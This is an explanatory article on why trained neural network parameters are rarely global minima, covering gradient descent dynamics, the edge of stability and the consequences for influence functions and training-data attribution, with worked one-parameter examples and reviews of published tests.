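# What a trained neural network's parameters mean when they are not a global minimum

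## What training finds when the loss is not convex

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. A large language model has billions of them. Training starts with random values for the parameters, then repeatedly measures the loss, which is the network's average error over a set of training examples, and changes the parameters slightly to reduce it.

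Training a linear regression finds parameters that minimise the loss, but training a neural network usually does not. A good deal of theory nevertheless assumes that the trained parameters are at a minimum and reasons from the properties that minima have. Influence functions, for instance, which estimate what would change if one training example counted for more or less, are classically derived at a minimum. When the parameters are not at a minimum, it is no longer obvious what an explanation of "the trained model" explains.

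### Loss, gradient and curvature

Write θ for the parameters and L(θ) for the loss. The gradient ∇L(θ) lists the slope of the loss in each parameter. Gradient descent repeatedly steps against the slope:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η ∇L(θ(t)),

where η is the step size, or learning rate. Computing the gradient over all the examples (the full batch) costs too much on large datasets, so in practice each step uses a small random batch. This is stochastic gradient descent, or SGD. Adam, the usual choice for language models, also rescales each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients. A number called the seed fixes a run's random choices, such as the initial parameters and the order of the data. The parameters that the run returns are its final parameters.

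Fine-tuning uses the same procedure but starts from a pretrained network and trains it on new data. Sometimes it adjusts only a compact "low-rank" correction to the weights.

A stationary point is a setting of the parameters where the gradient is zero. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, describes the curvature there. If all its eigenvalues are positive, the loss curves upward in every direction and the point is a local minimum, meaning no small change to the parameters lowers the loss. If some are positive and some negative, the point is a saddle. A zero eigenvalue marks a flat direction, along which the loss does not change to second order. A global minimum is a point where the loss is as low as it can be.

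A loss is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. Every stationary point of a convex loss is a global minimum, so gradient descent with small enough steps cannot settle anywhere else. Neural network losses are non-convex because the network multiplies the parameters of one layer by those of the next. For example, a network that multiplies its input by a and then by b can be trained to return the input unchanged, with loss (ab − 1)². The loss is 0 at a = b = 1 and at a = b = −1, but it is 1 at their midpoint, a = b = 0, so the line between the first two points passes below the graph.

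The loss may also have no global minimum. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers and language models, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right answer. With one example and one parameter, it can take the form log(1 + e^(−θ)), which keeps falling toward 0 as θ grows but never reaches it. Similarly, when a large classifier gets every training example right, scaling up its last layer lowers the loss slightly further. *Dynamical stability and chaos in artificial neural network trajectories along training* (2024) describes the resulting slow drift of the weights away from the origin within a region of low loss.

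### A loss with two minima

One parameter is enough to show most of what can happen. Take

L(θ) = (θ² − 1)² + 0.3θ.

The first term has two equally deep wells, at −1 and 1, and the second tilts the curve so that the left well is deeper. (Unlike an average of squared errors, this loss goes below zero, but adding a constant would fix that without moving the minima.) The slope, 4θ³ − 4θ + 0.3, is zero at three points. The loss has its global minimum, about −0.305, at θ ≈ −1.036, and a local minimum, about 0.294, at θ ≈ 0.960. Between them it has a local maximum, about 1.011, at θ ≈ 0.075.

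| Start | Step size | Where the run ends | Loss there |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.1 | −1.036 | −0.305 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.960 | 0.294 |
| −0.5 | 0.1, stopping after two steps | −0.856 | −0.186 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.960 | 0.294 |
| −1 | 0.25 | alternates between −1.163 and −0.827 | −0.224 and −0.148 |

With small steps, a run that starts to the left of the hump reaches the global minimum, while one that starts to the right reaches the local minimum. Runs from 0 and 0.1 therefore end almost two units apart. Each minimum has a basin, the set of starts from which descent leads to it, and a run in the local minimum's basin gets no signal that a lower minimum exists. In fine-tuning, the pretrained parameters are the start, so a pretrained θ of 0.9 goes to the local minimum at 0.960 however long the fine-tuning lasts.

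A saddle or a flat region can stall training even without a well. Adding a second parameter φ to the example, with a φ² term in the loss, turns the hump into a saddle, which is a minimum along φ and a maximum along θ. If training starts exactly on the line through the saddle in the φ direction, it converges to the saddle and stays there. If it starts 0.0001 to one side of that line, it escapes, but with a step size of 0.01 it takes about 180 steps to get 0.1 away, and the loss hardly changes for much of that time. If the loss did not depend on φ, φ would be a flat direction, and training would leave it at the value set by the random seed.

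The last row of the table has a different cause. Near a minimum with curvature a, each step multiplies the distance to the minimum by about 1 − ηa, so the distance shrinks only if a is below 2/η. With η = 0.25 that limit is 8, and the curvature is about 8.87 at the global minimum and 7.06 at the local one. Gradient descent can therefore settle at the local minimum but not at the global one, where it keeps alternating between two points on opposite sides of the minimum. The average loss over the two points is constant, and the gradient is nonzero at both.

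Training can also stop before it converges. The third run in the table was still moving toward the global minimum when it ended, so its final parameter is not a stationary point.

People deliberately stop training early because a lower training loss does not always mean a lower loss on new data. The training examples are a sample, and some of their patterns are accidental. Suppose the tilt 0.3θ is one such accident, and the loss on new data is (θ² − 1)² − 0.3θ, with the tilt reversed. The "failed" run at 0.960 then has a loss of −0.282 on new data, while the global minimum of the training loss has 0.316. In a real classifier, the accident may be a photograph of a wolf labeled "dog". Minimizing the training loss means learning to label this wolf a dog, which may lead the classifier to mislabel other wolves. The common remedy is to hold back some examples and stop training when the loss on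 them no longer falls. Another is weight decay, which adds a penalty on large weights to the training loss and so moves its minimum.

Developers of language models often stop training because the budget runs out. In *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 150 million parameters on 3 billion tokens (pieces of text). A curve they fitted to their best runs levels off at a loss of about 2.502, which the runs would approach only with more training. A lower loss would have been better in this case, but the extra training would have cost more money.

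### Proofs about wide networks and bad minima

The most optimistic theorems concern width, the number of units (neurons) in a layer. In a very wide network, under a suitable scaling, tiny changes to many parameters add up to a large change in the output, so training can fit the data while every parameter stays close to its initial value. Over so short a distance the network is nearly a linear function of its parameters:

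f(θ) ≈ f(θ₀) + ∇f(θ₀)·(θ − θ₀).

The squared error of a linear function is convex, and a linear function with more parameters than examples can usually fit every example exactly. Gradient descent then brings the training loss to zero. This argument applies to a network only if its parameters barely move during training. In networks of practical width they do move, as Meterez and colleagues note in reviewing earlier work, and the linear approximation from the start of training stops being accurate as the network forms its features. In some of the proofs, the loss also falls at every step. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) object in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* that it does not do so at reasonable step sizes.

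*Mean Field Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) uses a different infinite-width limit, in which the parameters can move away from their initial values. In this limit, any stationary point is a global minimum with zero loss. But the theorem assumes that training converges, which is in doubt, so it does not settle whether training an infinitely wide network reaches a global minimum.

A one-neuron example proves that finite networks can have bad local minima. Suppose the network computes v·max(0, wx + b) and has two training examples, input 1 with target 1 and input 2 with target 2. The parameters w = 1, b = 0, v = 1 fit both. If w is −1 instead, wx + b is −1 for the first example and −2 for the second, so the output is 0 for both and the average squared error is 2.5. Changing each parameter by up to 0.3 keeps wx + b negative for both examples, so the output and the loss don't change. These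 parameters are therefore a local minimum, even though the global minimum has a loss of 0. The gradient is zero there, so gradient descent started at this point stays there.

A wider layer has the same trap if all its neurons are dead in this way on every example. But training may rarely start in such a trap. In the example, with b = 0 and a random sign for each w, a layer of 100 neurons starts out entirely dead with probability 1 in 2¹⁰⁰. *Convergence to good non-optimal critical points in the training of neural networks* (2022) similarly argues that gradient descent from one random start gets past all the bad local minima with high probability. Its lemmas cover networks with a single input and descent in continuous time, a setting very different from that of a language model. The "good non-optimal" points in the title have a low loss but are not global minima.

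The theory for saddles is similar. In the two-parameter example, the starting points that lead to the saddle form a line in a plane, and a random start has no chance of landing on that line. *Avoidance of non-strict saddle points by blow-up* (2025) extends this kind of result to certain more degenerate saddles and leaves the general case as a conjecture. Random batches complicate the theory further. In a small network, *Type-II Saddles and Probabilistic Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) distinguishes saddles where a neuron's incoming weights are all zero from other saddles, and reports that the two kinds behave dramatically differently under stochastic training. Even where a theorem guarantees escape in the limit, a run of fixed length may stop before escaping.

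### Measurements of where runs end

Researchers have found flat directions in the loss almost everywhere they have looked. Arjevani (2026), in *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, reports that most eigenvalues of a trained network's Hessian are close to zero, while a few are much larger. In the paper's analysis of one family of global minima, for a three-layer network that sorts data into k classes, only 2k − 1 eigenvalues are clearly away from zero (29 for 15 classes), whatever the number of parameters. Most eigenvalues remain near zero even when the examples far outnumber the parameters, so a shortage of data does not explain the pattern. In networks generally, some of the flatness comes from symmetries, which are changes to the parameters that leave the computed function unchanged. So even when training reaches a minimum, it is usually one point in a broad region where the loss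 is nearly constant.

Many runs do not reach a stationary point. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Weights Do Not Converge to Stationary Points*, trained ResNet101, an image classifier, on the ImageNet photographs with the standard schedule, which divides the step size by ten every 30 epochs (passes through the data). Within each period the loss stopped changing, but the length of the gradient stayed roughly constant, well above zero. Constant step sizes of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 gave the same result, with larger gradients at smaller step sizes. A run of 300 epochs made no clear progress after about the fiftieth. Transformer-XL, a language model without the kinks of ResNet's activation function, also gave the same result. On CIFAR-10, a small image dataset that the network can fit almost perfectly, the gradient did go to zero. The finding therefore applies to large tasks on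 which the model does not overfit, which are the tasks that matter most for current systems.

The same work also proves that for plain layered networks trained by SGD with weight decay, the average change in the loss per step shrinks roughly as 1/√n over n steps, even if the gradient never vanishes. The theorem requires small initial weights, which the researchers admit may not hold in practice, and it does not establish how low the loss is when it stops changing.

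Cohen and colleagues supplied much of the mechanism. They trained networks with full-batch gradient descent, which removes the randomness of batches, and tracked the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, called the sharpness. It rose during training until it reached 2/η, the limit that traps the last run in the table above. On a quadratic loss, the parameters would diverge beyond that limit. In the networks, they oscillated, and the loss went up and down from step to step but kept falling over longer stretches, while the sharpness hovered at or just above 2/η. Cohen and colleagues call this the edge of stability. Smaller steps avoid it, but training then takes many more of them. For one image classifier on CIFAR-10, the sharpness would have climbed to 2,227.6, so a stable step size had to be below 0.0009 and training would have taken at least 16,622 steps, compared with 329 at a step size of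 0.16. Ahn, Zhang and Sra (2022), in *Understanding the unstable convergence of gradient descent*, add that gradient descent may have no suitable point to converge to, because the stationary points near its path can all be too sharp for the step size, and with weight decay a network's loss can have no stationary points.

In real training, which uses random batches, the sharpness of the full loss does not settle at 2/η. Andreyev and Beneventano (2024) found in *Edge of Stochastic Stability* that the curvature of each batch's loss along that batch's gradient, averaged over batches, does settle at 2/η. Their experiments mainly use fixed learning rates and standard architectures. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) proposes an explanation for why the sharpness of the full loss stays below 2/η.

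The evidence for language models is recent and partly disputed. In *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined pretraining runs of models with up to 787 million parameters. Every run had persistent negative curvature, meaning directions in which the loss bends downward. A local minimum has no such directions, so these parameters were at neither a local nor a global minimum. Training was also often at the edge of stability, but not with small batches or once the learning rate had decayed far enough. Meterez and colleagues dispute the small-batch result because Cai and colleagues' tests ran for at most 50 steps, which covers very little text when batches are small. In longer tests by Meterez and colleagues, the 150-million-parameter model mostly trained within a factor of two of an edge at every batch size they tried. With small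 and medium batches this was a stochastic edge, set by batch noise, and with the largest batches it was the ordinary edge described by Cohen and colleagues. The objection seems sound, though it rests on one model size.

Both groups agree that runs leave the edge as the learning rate decays, and most language-model training ends with such a decay. Bouncing therefore describes the middle of a run better than its final parameters. The negative curvature remains, but it may matter less than it sounds, because late in training a language model behaves much as if it were partway down a convex bowl. Meterez and colleagues replaced the loss near each checkpoint (a saved copy of the parameters) with a convex quadratic that leaves out the negative curvature, and trained on that instead. Early in training, the substitute failed almost at once. From the 90% checkpoint, it predicted the fall in the true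 loss to within a tenth for between 8.4% and 10% of the whole training budget, and 10% was the most the test allowed.

*Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (2026) approximates gradient descent with smooth curves that account for its oscillation. On a small network, these curves stay close to the actual parameters through three successive arrivals at the edge of stability, while a curve that ignores the oscillation drifts away.

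Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025), in *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 from different seeds and found paths of low loss between the final parameters. For these networks, then, the solutions are not simply separate basins with a barrier of high loss between them. The loss along a path was often lower than at either end, which is direct evidence that the ends were not global minima of that loss. Training runs do not move along the path to these better points because the curvature rises away from the ends, and the noise from batch training pushes the parameters back toward flatter regions. When the researchers placed a network on the path and trained it with batches of 16, constraining it to the path, it returned to the end even where that meant the loss increased. Larger steps and smaller batches made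 it return faster. Where a run ends therefore depends on the batch size and the step size, even though neither is part of the loss function.

In response, Zhang and colleagues ask whether the distribution of the weights settles over a long stretch of training, rather than whether the weights converge to a single point. The last run in the table settles in this sense, into an even split between −1.163 and −0.827. *On the generalization of learning algorithms that do not converge* (2022) considers the learned function instead of the weights, and argues that quantities computed from it can converge in distribution even when the weights do not. But a company that releases a model ships one file of weights, from one run that somebody stopped on a particular day. This leaves open what to call that model if it is not "the minimiser".

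## The trained model defined as a minimum of the loss

The simplest definition of a trained model leaves the training run out. The architecture and the training data determine a loss, and the trained model is whatever setting of the parameters makes that loss smallest. Write ℓᵢ(θ) for the loss on training example i, and suppose there are n examples. Then

L(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓᵢ(θ) and θ* = argmin L(θ),

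where argmin L(θ) means the value of θ at which L is lowest. The step size, the order of the batches and the moment when somebody stopped the run do not appear. This makes the model a function of the data alone, so a question about the data has an exact answer, at least on paper.

The usual question is how the model would differ without one particular training example. Leave-one-out retraining answers this directly. We delete example k, find the minimum θ*₋ₖ of the loss on the remaining examples, and compare some measurement m, such as the loss on a test example, between this model and the original θ*. The difference m(θ*₋ₖ) − m(θ*) is the target quantity, the exact number that an attribution method is supposed to estimate. When m is the loss on a test example, a positive difference means that example k was helping the model with that test example.

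A hospital example in Koh and Liang (2017), *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, shows why someone might want this number. They trained a logistic regression, whose loss is convex, to predict which of about 20,000 diabetic patients would return to hospital. Before training, they removed 20 of the 24 children from the data, and three of the remaining four had returned. The model then misclassified many children in the test set. The cause was not clear from the weights, since 14 of the 127 features had a larger weight than the one marking a patient as a child. But when Koh and Liang picked one misclassified child and estimated how much each training patient influenced that prediction, the four children were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient.

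They got those estimates from an influence function instead of retraining the model 20,000 times. Statisticians had developed influence functions decades earlier, mostly for small linear models.

### Deriving the influence function

Instead of deleting example k outright, change its weight by a small amount ε:

L(θ, ε) = L(θ) + ε ℓₖ(θ).

At ε = 0 this is the original loss, and at ε = −1/n example k is gone. (The other terms are still divided by n rather than n − 1, but that doesn't move the minimum.) Let θ(ε) be the minimum for a given ε. The gradient is zero at a minimum, so

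∇L(θ(ε)) + ε ∇ℓₖ(θ(ε)) = 0.

To differentiate this equation, θ(ε) has to be a smooth function of ε, which the implicit function theorem guarantees under one condition. Suppose a system of equations F(θ, ε) = 0 holds at some point, with as many equations as parameters. If the matrix of derivatives of F with respect to θ is invertible there, then for every nearby ε the system has exactly one solution close to the original one, and that solution changes smoothly with ε. In this case F is the gradient, so the matrix is the Hessian H. Differentiating with respect to ε gives

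[∇²L(θ(ε)) + ε ∇²ℓₖ(θ(ε))] θ′(ε) + ∇ℓₖ(θ(ε)) = 0,

and setting ε = 0 and solving for θ′(0) gives the influence function:

θ′(0) = −H⁻¹ ∇ℓₖ(θ*).

Deleting the example means taking a step of −1/n along this slope. The parameters and the measurement then change by approximately

θ*₋ₖ − θ* ≈ (1/n) H⁻¹ ∇ℓₖ(θ*),

m(θ*₋ₖ) − m(θ*) ≈ (1/n) ∇m(θ*) · H⁻¹ ∇ℓₖ(θ*).

At the minimum, the gradients of all the examples' losses sum to zero. If example k is removed, the parameters move until the remaining gradients sum to zero again. The Hessian measures how quickly the other examples' total gradient changes as the parameters move, so offsetting a given gradient takes a larger move in directions where the curvature is low.

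The derivation rests on four premises:

- The loss has a unique minimum.
- Training reaches the minimum, both with example k and without it.
- The Hessian is invertible at the minimum.
- A change of 1/n in the weight of an example is small enough for a straight-line approximation.

Koh and Liang assume that the loss is strictly convex, which rules out a second minimum, and that the Hessian is positive definite (all its eigenvalues are positive), which makes it invertible. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) explicitly state the assumption that there is a single minimum and that training finds it, then replace it with a definition based on many runs. The derivation in *Under the Influence* (2026) still assumes that the trained parameters are a true global minimum.

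### More than one minimum

If several parameter settings share the lowest loss, argmin L(θ) contains all of them. If the loss keeps falling as the weights grow, as cross-entropy can, argmin L(θ) is empty. In either case, θ*₋ₖ − θ* has no definite value without a rule for choosing a point.

Deleting a training example can create this problem. The earlier loss (θ² − 1)² + 0.3θ has its global minimum at about −1.036. If the tilt 0.3θ is the contribution of one example, deleting that example leaves two equally deep minima, at −1 and 1. The definition then doesn't determine whether the deletion moves θ by about 0.036 or about 2.036.

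The formula can apply even where the definition doesn't, because its derivation used only a zero gradient and an invertible Hessian, and a local minimum can have both. At the local minimum of 0.960, the curvature is about 7.06, so the formula predicts that removing the tilt moves the minimum by 0.3/7.06 ≈ 0.042, to about 1.003. The minimum actually moves to 1.000. The formula works equally well for the minimum on the other side, where it predicts a move from −1.036 to −1.002 and the actual move is to −1.000.

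The small errors come from the straight-line approximation. The curvature changes between 0.960 and 1.000, but the formula uses only its value at the start, so it overstates the shift by about 7%. If the tilt is only halved, the overstatement drops to about 3%.

Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023) prove the general version in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*. Their Theorem 1 assumes a smooth loss and an invertible Hessian at some point θ₀, but not convexity. For small ε, exactly one point near θ₀ has the same gradient under the reweighted loss as θ₀ has under the original loss, and the influence function gives the rate at which this point moves as ε changes. If θ₀ is a stationary point, that gradient is zero, so the nearby point is also stationary under the reweighted loss. If θ₀ is a strict local minimum, so is the nearby point, because the curvature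 changes continuously and stays positive for small ε. Mlodozeniec and colleagues give a similar derivation in an appendix and call it a "prevalent misconception" that influence functions apply only to convex losses.

The theorem covers even points where no one would expect a model to be. One is the hump between the two wells, at 0.075, where the curvature is about −3.93. The formula predicts that removing the tilt moves the hump to −0.001, close to its actual new position of 0, but gradient descent moves away from a hump. The theorem also applies where the gradient is not zero. One of the earlier runs stopped after two steps at −0.856, where the slope is about 1.21. Its counterpart on the loss without the tilt is −0.782, the nearby point with the same slope. That point is well defined, but there is no particular reason to expect retraining to end there.

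Even at a proper local minimum, the theorem describes the loss, not the result of retraining. Without the tilt, a run from 0.960 goes to 1.000, as the formula predicts, but a run from −0.5 goes to −1.000. Someone who retrains the model from a new random start may therefore find that the parameter has moved almost two units from 0.960, although deleting the example accounts for a change of only 0.04.

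Keeping the same start does not always help. With a step size of 0.1, a run on the full loss from 0.05 goes left and ends at −1.036. Removing the tilt moves the hump from 0.075 to 0, so a run from the same start goes right and ends at 1.000. The formula's answer of −1.002 accurately describes what happened to the left minimum. But the leave-one-out question is what this training run would have produced without the example, and for that the formula is wrong by two units, even though neither run involves randomness. All starts between 0 and 0.075 behave this way.

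*Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) gives a condition under which retraining must return to the same stationary point. If the Hessian at that point is positive definite, some neighbourhood of the point contains no other stationary point, so a retraining run that converges inside the neighbourhood must converge to that point. For a strongly convex loss, the neighbourhood is the whole space, so the run only has to converge. For a neural network, it must also be shown that the run ends inside the neighbourhood, and Schioppa and colleagues stress that nothing guarantees this. They also show that the original and retrained parameters can drift apart as training continues, which is a problem for any definition that involves the training procedure.

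### Flat directions, negative curvature and damping

The remaining premise is that the Hessian is invertible. Inverting a matrix turns each eigenvalue a into 1/a, so the inverse Hessian multiplies the example's gradient by 1,000 along a direction with curvature 0.001. If any direction has zero curvature, the Hessian has no inverse. Most eigenvalues of a trained network's Hessian are close to zero, so these problems are normal.

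An influence function can fail even at a strict minimum. The function θ⁴ has a strict minimum at 0, but its curvature there is zero. Adding a small term εθ moves the minimum to −(ε/4)^(1/3). For ε = 0.001, the minimum moves by 0.063, or 63 times ε, and this ratio grows without limit as ε shrinks to zero. The minimum moves continuously, but its rate of movement at ε = 0, which the influence function is meant to measure, is infinite.

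Negative eigenvalues cause a different error. They can be inverted, but the inverse is also negative, so along the corresponding eigenvectors, increasing the weight of an example appears to move the parameters in the direction that increases the loss on that example. A maximum of the loss along an eigenvector does move this way, but training moves the parameters in the opposite direction.

The usual repair is damping, which replaces H with H + λI, where I is the identity matrix and λ is a positive number. This adds λ to every eigenvalue. *Influence Functions for Edge Edits in Non-Convex Graph Neural Networks* (2025) describes damping as a way to get a positive definite matrix when the loss is not convex. Damping achieves this only if λ is larger than the size of the most negative eigenvalue. It can also make matters worse by moving a negative eigenvalue close to zero. With λ = 0.01, an eigenvalue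 of −0.0099 becomes 0.0001, and the formula multiplies the gradient in that direction by 10,000.

The λ needed to make all the eigenvalues positive depends on the network. In Schioppa and colleagues' experiments with a ResNet image classifier, the smallest eigenvalue was about −5, while the regularisation was on the order of 10⁻⁴. That regularisation matches the weight decay they used in training, not a λ they chose for the inverse. Adding 10⁻⁴ to −5 barely changes it. A λ of 5.1 would make all the eigenvalues positive, but it would also raise a curvature of 0.1 to 5.2, shrinking the predicted movement in that direction by a factor of about 50.

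Damping also changes the loss that the formula describes. The damped formula gives the exact response for a quadratic approximation of L around the trained parameters plus a penalty of (λ/2)‖θ − θ*‖² for moving away from them. The penalty hardly matters in directions of high curvature. In a flat direction, only the penalty holds the parameters in place, so the choice of λ sets the size of the predicted response relative to the gradient. The response is 100 times the gradient with λ = 0.01 and 1,000 times with λ = 0.001. Leave-one-out retraining on the original loss has no such penalty. Weight decay, unlike damping, changes the parameters that training finds as well as the Hessian.

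Schioppa and colleagues prefer to hold the parameters fixed in the flat directions and apply the theorem only to the remaining ones. In practice, they keep the directions whose eigenvalues are largest in absolute value, 32 of them in one set of experiments. This avoids dividing by numbers near zero and needs no λ, but they still have to choose how many directions to keep. Negative eigenvalues stay negative, so the result still describes a nearby stationary point that may not be a minimum.

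Influence scores also depend on how the inverse is computed. Inverting a matrix with millions of rows is impractical, so researchers solve for H⁻¹∇ℓₖ iteratively. Conjugate gradients, a standard algorithm for this, assumes a positive definite matrix. When Schioppa and colleagues used it, the resulting scores had no predictive power, with correlations around zero. The conjugate residual method, a related algorithm that does not need positive definiteness, fixed this. Some reported failures of influence functions on neural networks may therefore be due to the solver.

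### Tests on trained networks

Koh and Liang first tested the formula where the premises hold. They trained a logistic regression with 7,840 parameters on 55,000 images of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, with weight decay. They then deleted each of the 500 most influential examples in turn and retrained. The predicted and actual changes in the loss on a test image matched closely. Because the loss was convex and the model had converged, this mainly showed that deleting one example is a small enough change for the formula to work.

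Their test on a neural network met neither the convexity nor the convergence condition. They trained a convolutional image classifier with only 2,616 parameters on a tenth of MNIST, because retraining a bigger network many times would have taken too much computation. It had not converged after 500,000 steps, because another 500,000 reduced the training loss from 0.14 to 0.12. The Hessian was not positive definite, so they added damping with λ = 0.01. They deleted each of the 100 most influential examples in turn and continued training from the existing parameters for 30,000 steps. The correlation between the predicted and actual changes in test loss was 0.86, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship.

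This is an impressive result for a formula whose premises had failed, but two features of the test made it easier than it looks. Retraining started from the trained parameters, so the network had little opportunity to end up in a different basin, and the test says almost nothing about retraining from scratch. A correlation is also unaffected by adding the same amount to every value. In an appendix, Koh and Liang consider parameters near a local minimum where some gradient g is left over, and work out a single Newton step, which jumps to the stationary point of the local quadratic approximation. After reweighting example k, the step is approximately

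−H⁻¹g − ε H⁻¹∇ℓₖ.

The first part is progress that training had not yet made, and it is the same whichever example is deleted. The second part is the change the influence function predicts. So the formula could miss most of the movement during retraining and still correlate well with the differences between deletions. That is enough for ranking examples, but the definition was supposed to give the whole change in the parameters.

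Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, tested many more networks. They began with Iris, a dataset of 150 flowers, and a network small enough to compute the Hessian exactly. With weight decay, the rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.97. Without it, the Hessian was singular (not invertible), so they added damping of 0.001, and the correlation fell to 0.508. The predicted parameter changes were also much further from the actual ones. This is the cleanest test of the invertibility premise, because the Hessian was exact and training had finished. Widening the network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also lowered the correlation.

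The results were uneven on larger networks. The table gives the Pearson correlations for the test image with the highest loss, over the 40 most influential training examples. The networks get deeper from top to bottom.

| Network | MNIST, weight decay | MNIST, none | CIFAR-10, weight decay | CIFAR-10, none |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small convolutional network | 0.95 | 0.41 | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.83 | 0.18 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
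| VGG13 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| VGG14 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| ResNet18 | 0.49 | 0.14 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| ResNet50 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.46 | 0.32 |

Weight decay helped the two smallest networks a great deal, but on CIFAR-10 three of the larger networks did better without it, so an invertible Hessian can't fully explain the results. In a repeat of Koh and Liang's small MNIST experiment, the rank correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 depending on the test image, and it was much lower for training examples with modest influence scores than for the top 100.

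For ImageNet, with 1.2 million training images, the correlations were below 0.15. Basu and colleagues doubt the retraining results here as much as the formula. When they trained the original ResNet50 for two more epochs on all the data, without deleting any images, the loss fell by 0.679 on one test image and rose by 0.066 on another. Changes of that size can hide the effect of one image in 1.2 million. A large dataset makes the perturbation smaller, as the formula requires, but makes its effect harder to detect in a model that has not converged.

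Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, repeated the Iris experiment 50 times and found no statistically significant effect of width or depth. Basu and colleagues had reported no significance tests, so their trend on Iris may have been noise. But Epifano and colleagues did not repeat the experiment exactly, since they retrained only the last layer and chose the training examples differently. The two groups' results agree on larger problems. In Epifano and colleagues' experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the correlation was significant only for a small fully connected network on MNIST, and it fell sharply as the number of parameters grew.

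Epifano and colleagues blame the tests for much of this. They criticize rank correlation by showing two cases with the same value of about 0.85, one where the predictions follow the true changes and one where the predictions are far off. They also criticize retraining from the trained parameters. Basu and colleagues had compared it with retraining from scratch and found small differences in the parameters and similar correlations, but Epifano and colleagues object that nobody had shown this for large datasets. When they retrained from the trained parameters on Iris, the loss on the test example settled smoothly, but on MNIST it jumped sharply, which they take as a sign that the network had left its original minimum.

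The jumps alone are weak evidence that the network moved to another minimum, because the loss can also jump when a network trains at the edge of stability and stays in the same region. If the interpretation is right, though, the network can fail to return to its minimum even when retraining starts there. Some of the low correlations would then reflect a move to another minimum, which the influence function is not meant to predict.

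## The trained model defined as the parameters in hand

People who download an open-weight model get its parameters but usually cannot repeat the training run that produced them. For them, the trained model is θˢ, the final parameters, whether or not these minimise anything. If we adopt this definition, retraining without example k produces a different model, so it does not show how k affected θˢ. We ask instead how θˢ would change if k were given less weight.

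"Respond" still needs an exact meaning. Suppose a model has a single parameter θ, which is its prediction for every input, and is trained on 100 examples with squared-error loss. The targets average 3, so the loss is lowest at θ = 3, but training stopped at θˢ = 2. One example has a target of 12, and the other 99 targets average about 2.909. If we delete that example and train from 2 until convergence, the prediction rises by about 0.909, although removing an unusually high target should lower it. Finishing the training would alone add 1, which hides the deletion's effect of about −0.091.

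### Five differences between influence estimates and retraining

Basu and colleagues had found that influence-function estimates correlate poorly with the results of retraining, and concluded that influence functions are fragile. Bae, Ng and colleagues, in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022), asked where the mismatch comes from. They started with full retraining and made five changes, one at a time, to reach the number that influence-function software computes.

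Retraining can begin from the original initial parameters (a cold start) or from the trained ones (a warm start). An influence function describes small movements around the trained parameters, so it is closer to a warm start. Suppose a network has two parameters, a and b, both initially 0, and two training examples with losses (a − 1)² and (b − 1)². Training ends at a = b = 1. If we delete the second example and retrain, the remaining loss doesn't depend on b, so b keeps its starting value, which is 0 for a cold start and 1 for a warm start. The influence function also predicts that b stays at 1, because the second example's gradient is zero there, even though b reached 1 only because of that example.

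The second difference, the proximity gap, comes from the penalty that damping puts on moving away from the trained parameters.

The third is non-convergence. When training stopped early, as with the model that stopped at 2, retraining finishes the interrupted run as well as removing the example. Bae and colleagues regard the extra training as a nuisance, and argue that influence functions are more useful than retraining in this respect.

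The last two changes, linearisation and solver error, introduce approximation error. Linearisation replaces the network's outputs with a linear approximation and the loss with a quadratic one. Solver error comes from computing the inverse iteratively and stopping early. LiSSA, a common solver, estimates the inverse by summing a long series of terms from random batches, and cutting the series short adds some damping. Koh and Liang found LiSSA more accurate than conjugate gradients, but Bae and colleagues traced the difference to software that used different damping strengths for the two.

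### The proximal Bregman response function

Bae and colleagues then looked for a target quantity that already includes the first three changes. Let fᵢ(θ) be the network's output for example i, and let cᵢ(y) be the loss on that example as a function of the output y, so that ℓᵢ(θ) = cᵢ(fᵢ(θ)). They replace each example's loss with a Bregman divergence, which is the loss minus its tangent at the current output:

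Dᵢ(θ) = cᵢ(fᵢ(θ)) − cᵢ(fᵢ(θˢ)) − ∇cᵢ(fᵢ(θˢ)) · (fᵢ(θ) − fᵢ(θˢ)).

A convex function never falls below its tangent, so Dᵢ is never negative, and it is zero at θˢ. For this to hold, the loss only has to be convex in the network's outputs. Squared error and cross-entropy both are, even when they are far from convex in the parameters. For squared error, Dᵢ is the squared distance between the new output and the old one. For cross-entropy, it measures how far the new predicted probabilities are from the old ones. In both cases Dᵢ does not depend on the true label, so it penalizes departures from the model's earlier predictions whether or not those predictions were right.

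The proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) is the θ that minimises

(1/n) Σᵢ Dᵢ(θ) − ε ℓₖ(θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖².

The first term keeps the predictions on the training data close to their current values. The second raises the loss on example k, and setting ε = 1/n corresponds to deleting that example. The third, the damping penalty, keeps the parameters close to their current values.

When ε = 0, the second term vanishes. The other two are both zero at θˢ, and the damping penalty is positive everywhere else. So θˢ is the unique minimum of this objective however early training stopped. The implicit function theorem can then do its usual work, and the estimated change from deleting example k is

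(1/n) (G + λI)⁻¹ ∇ℓₖ(θˢ).

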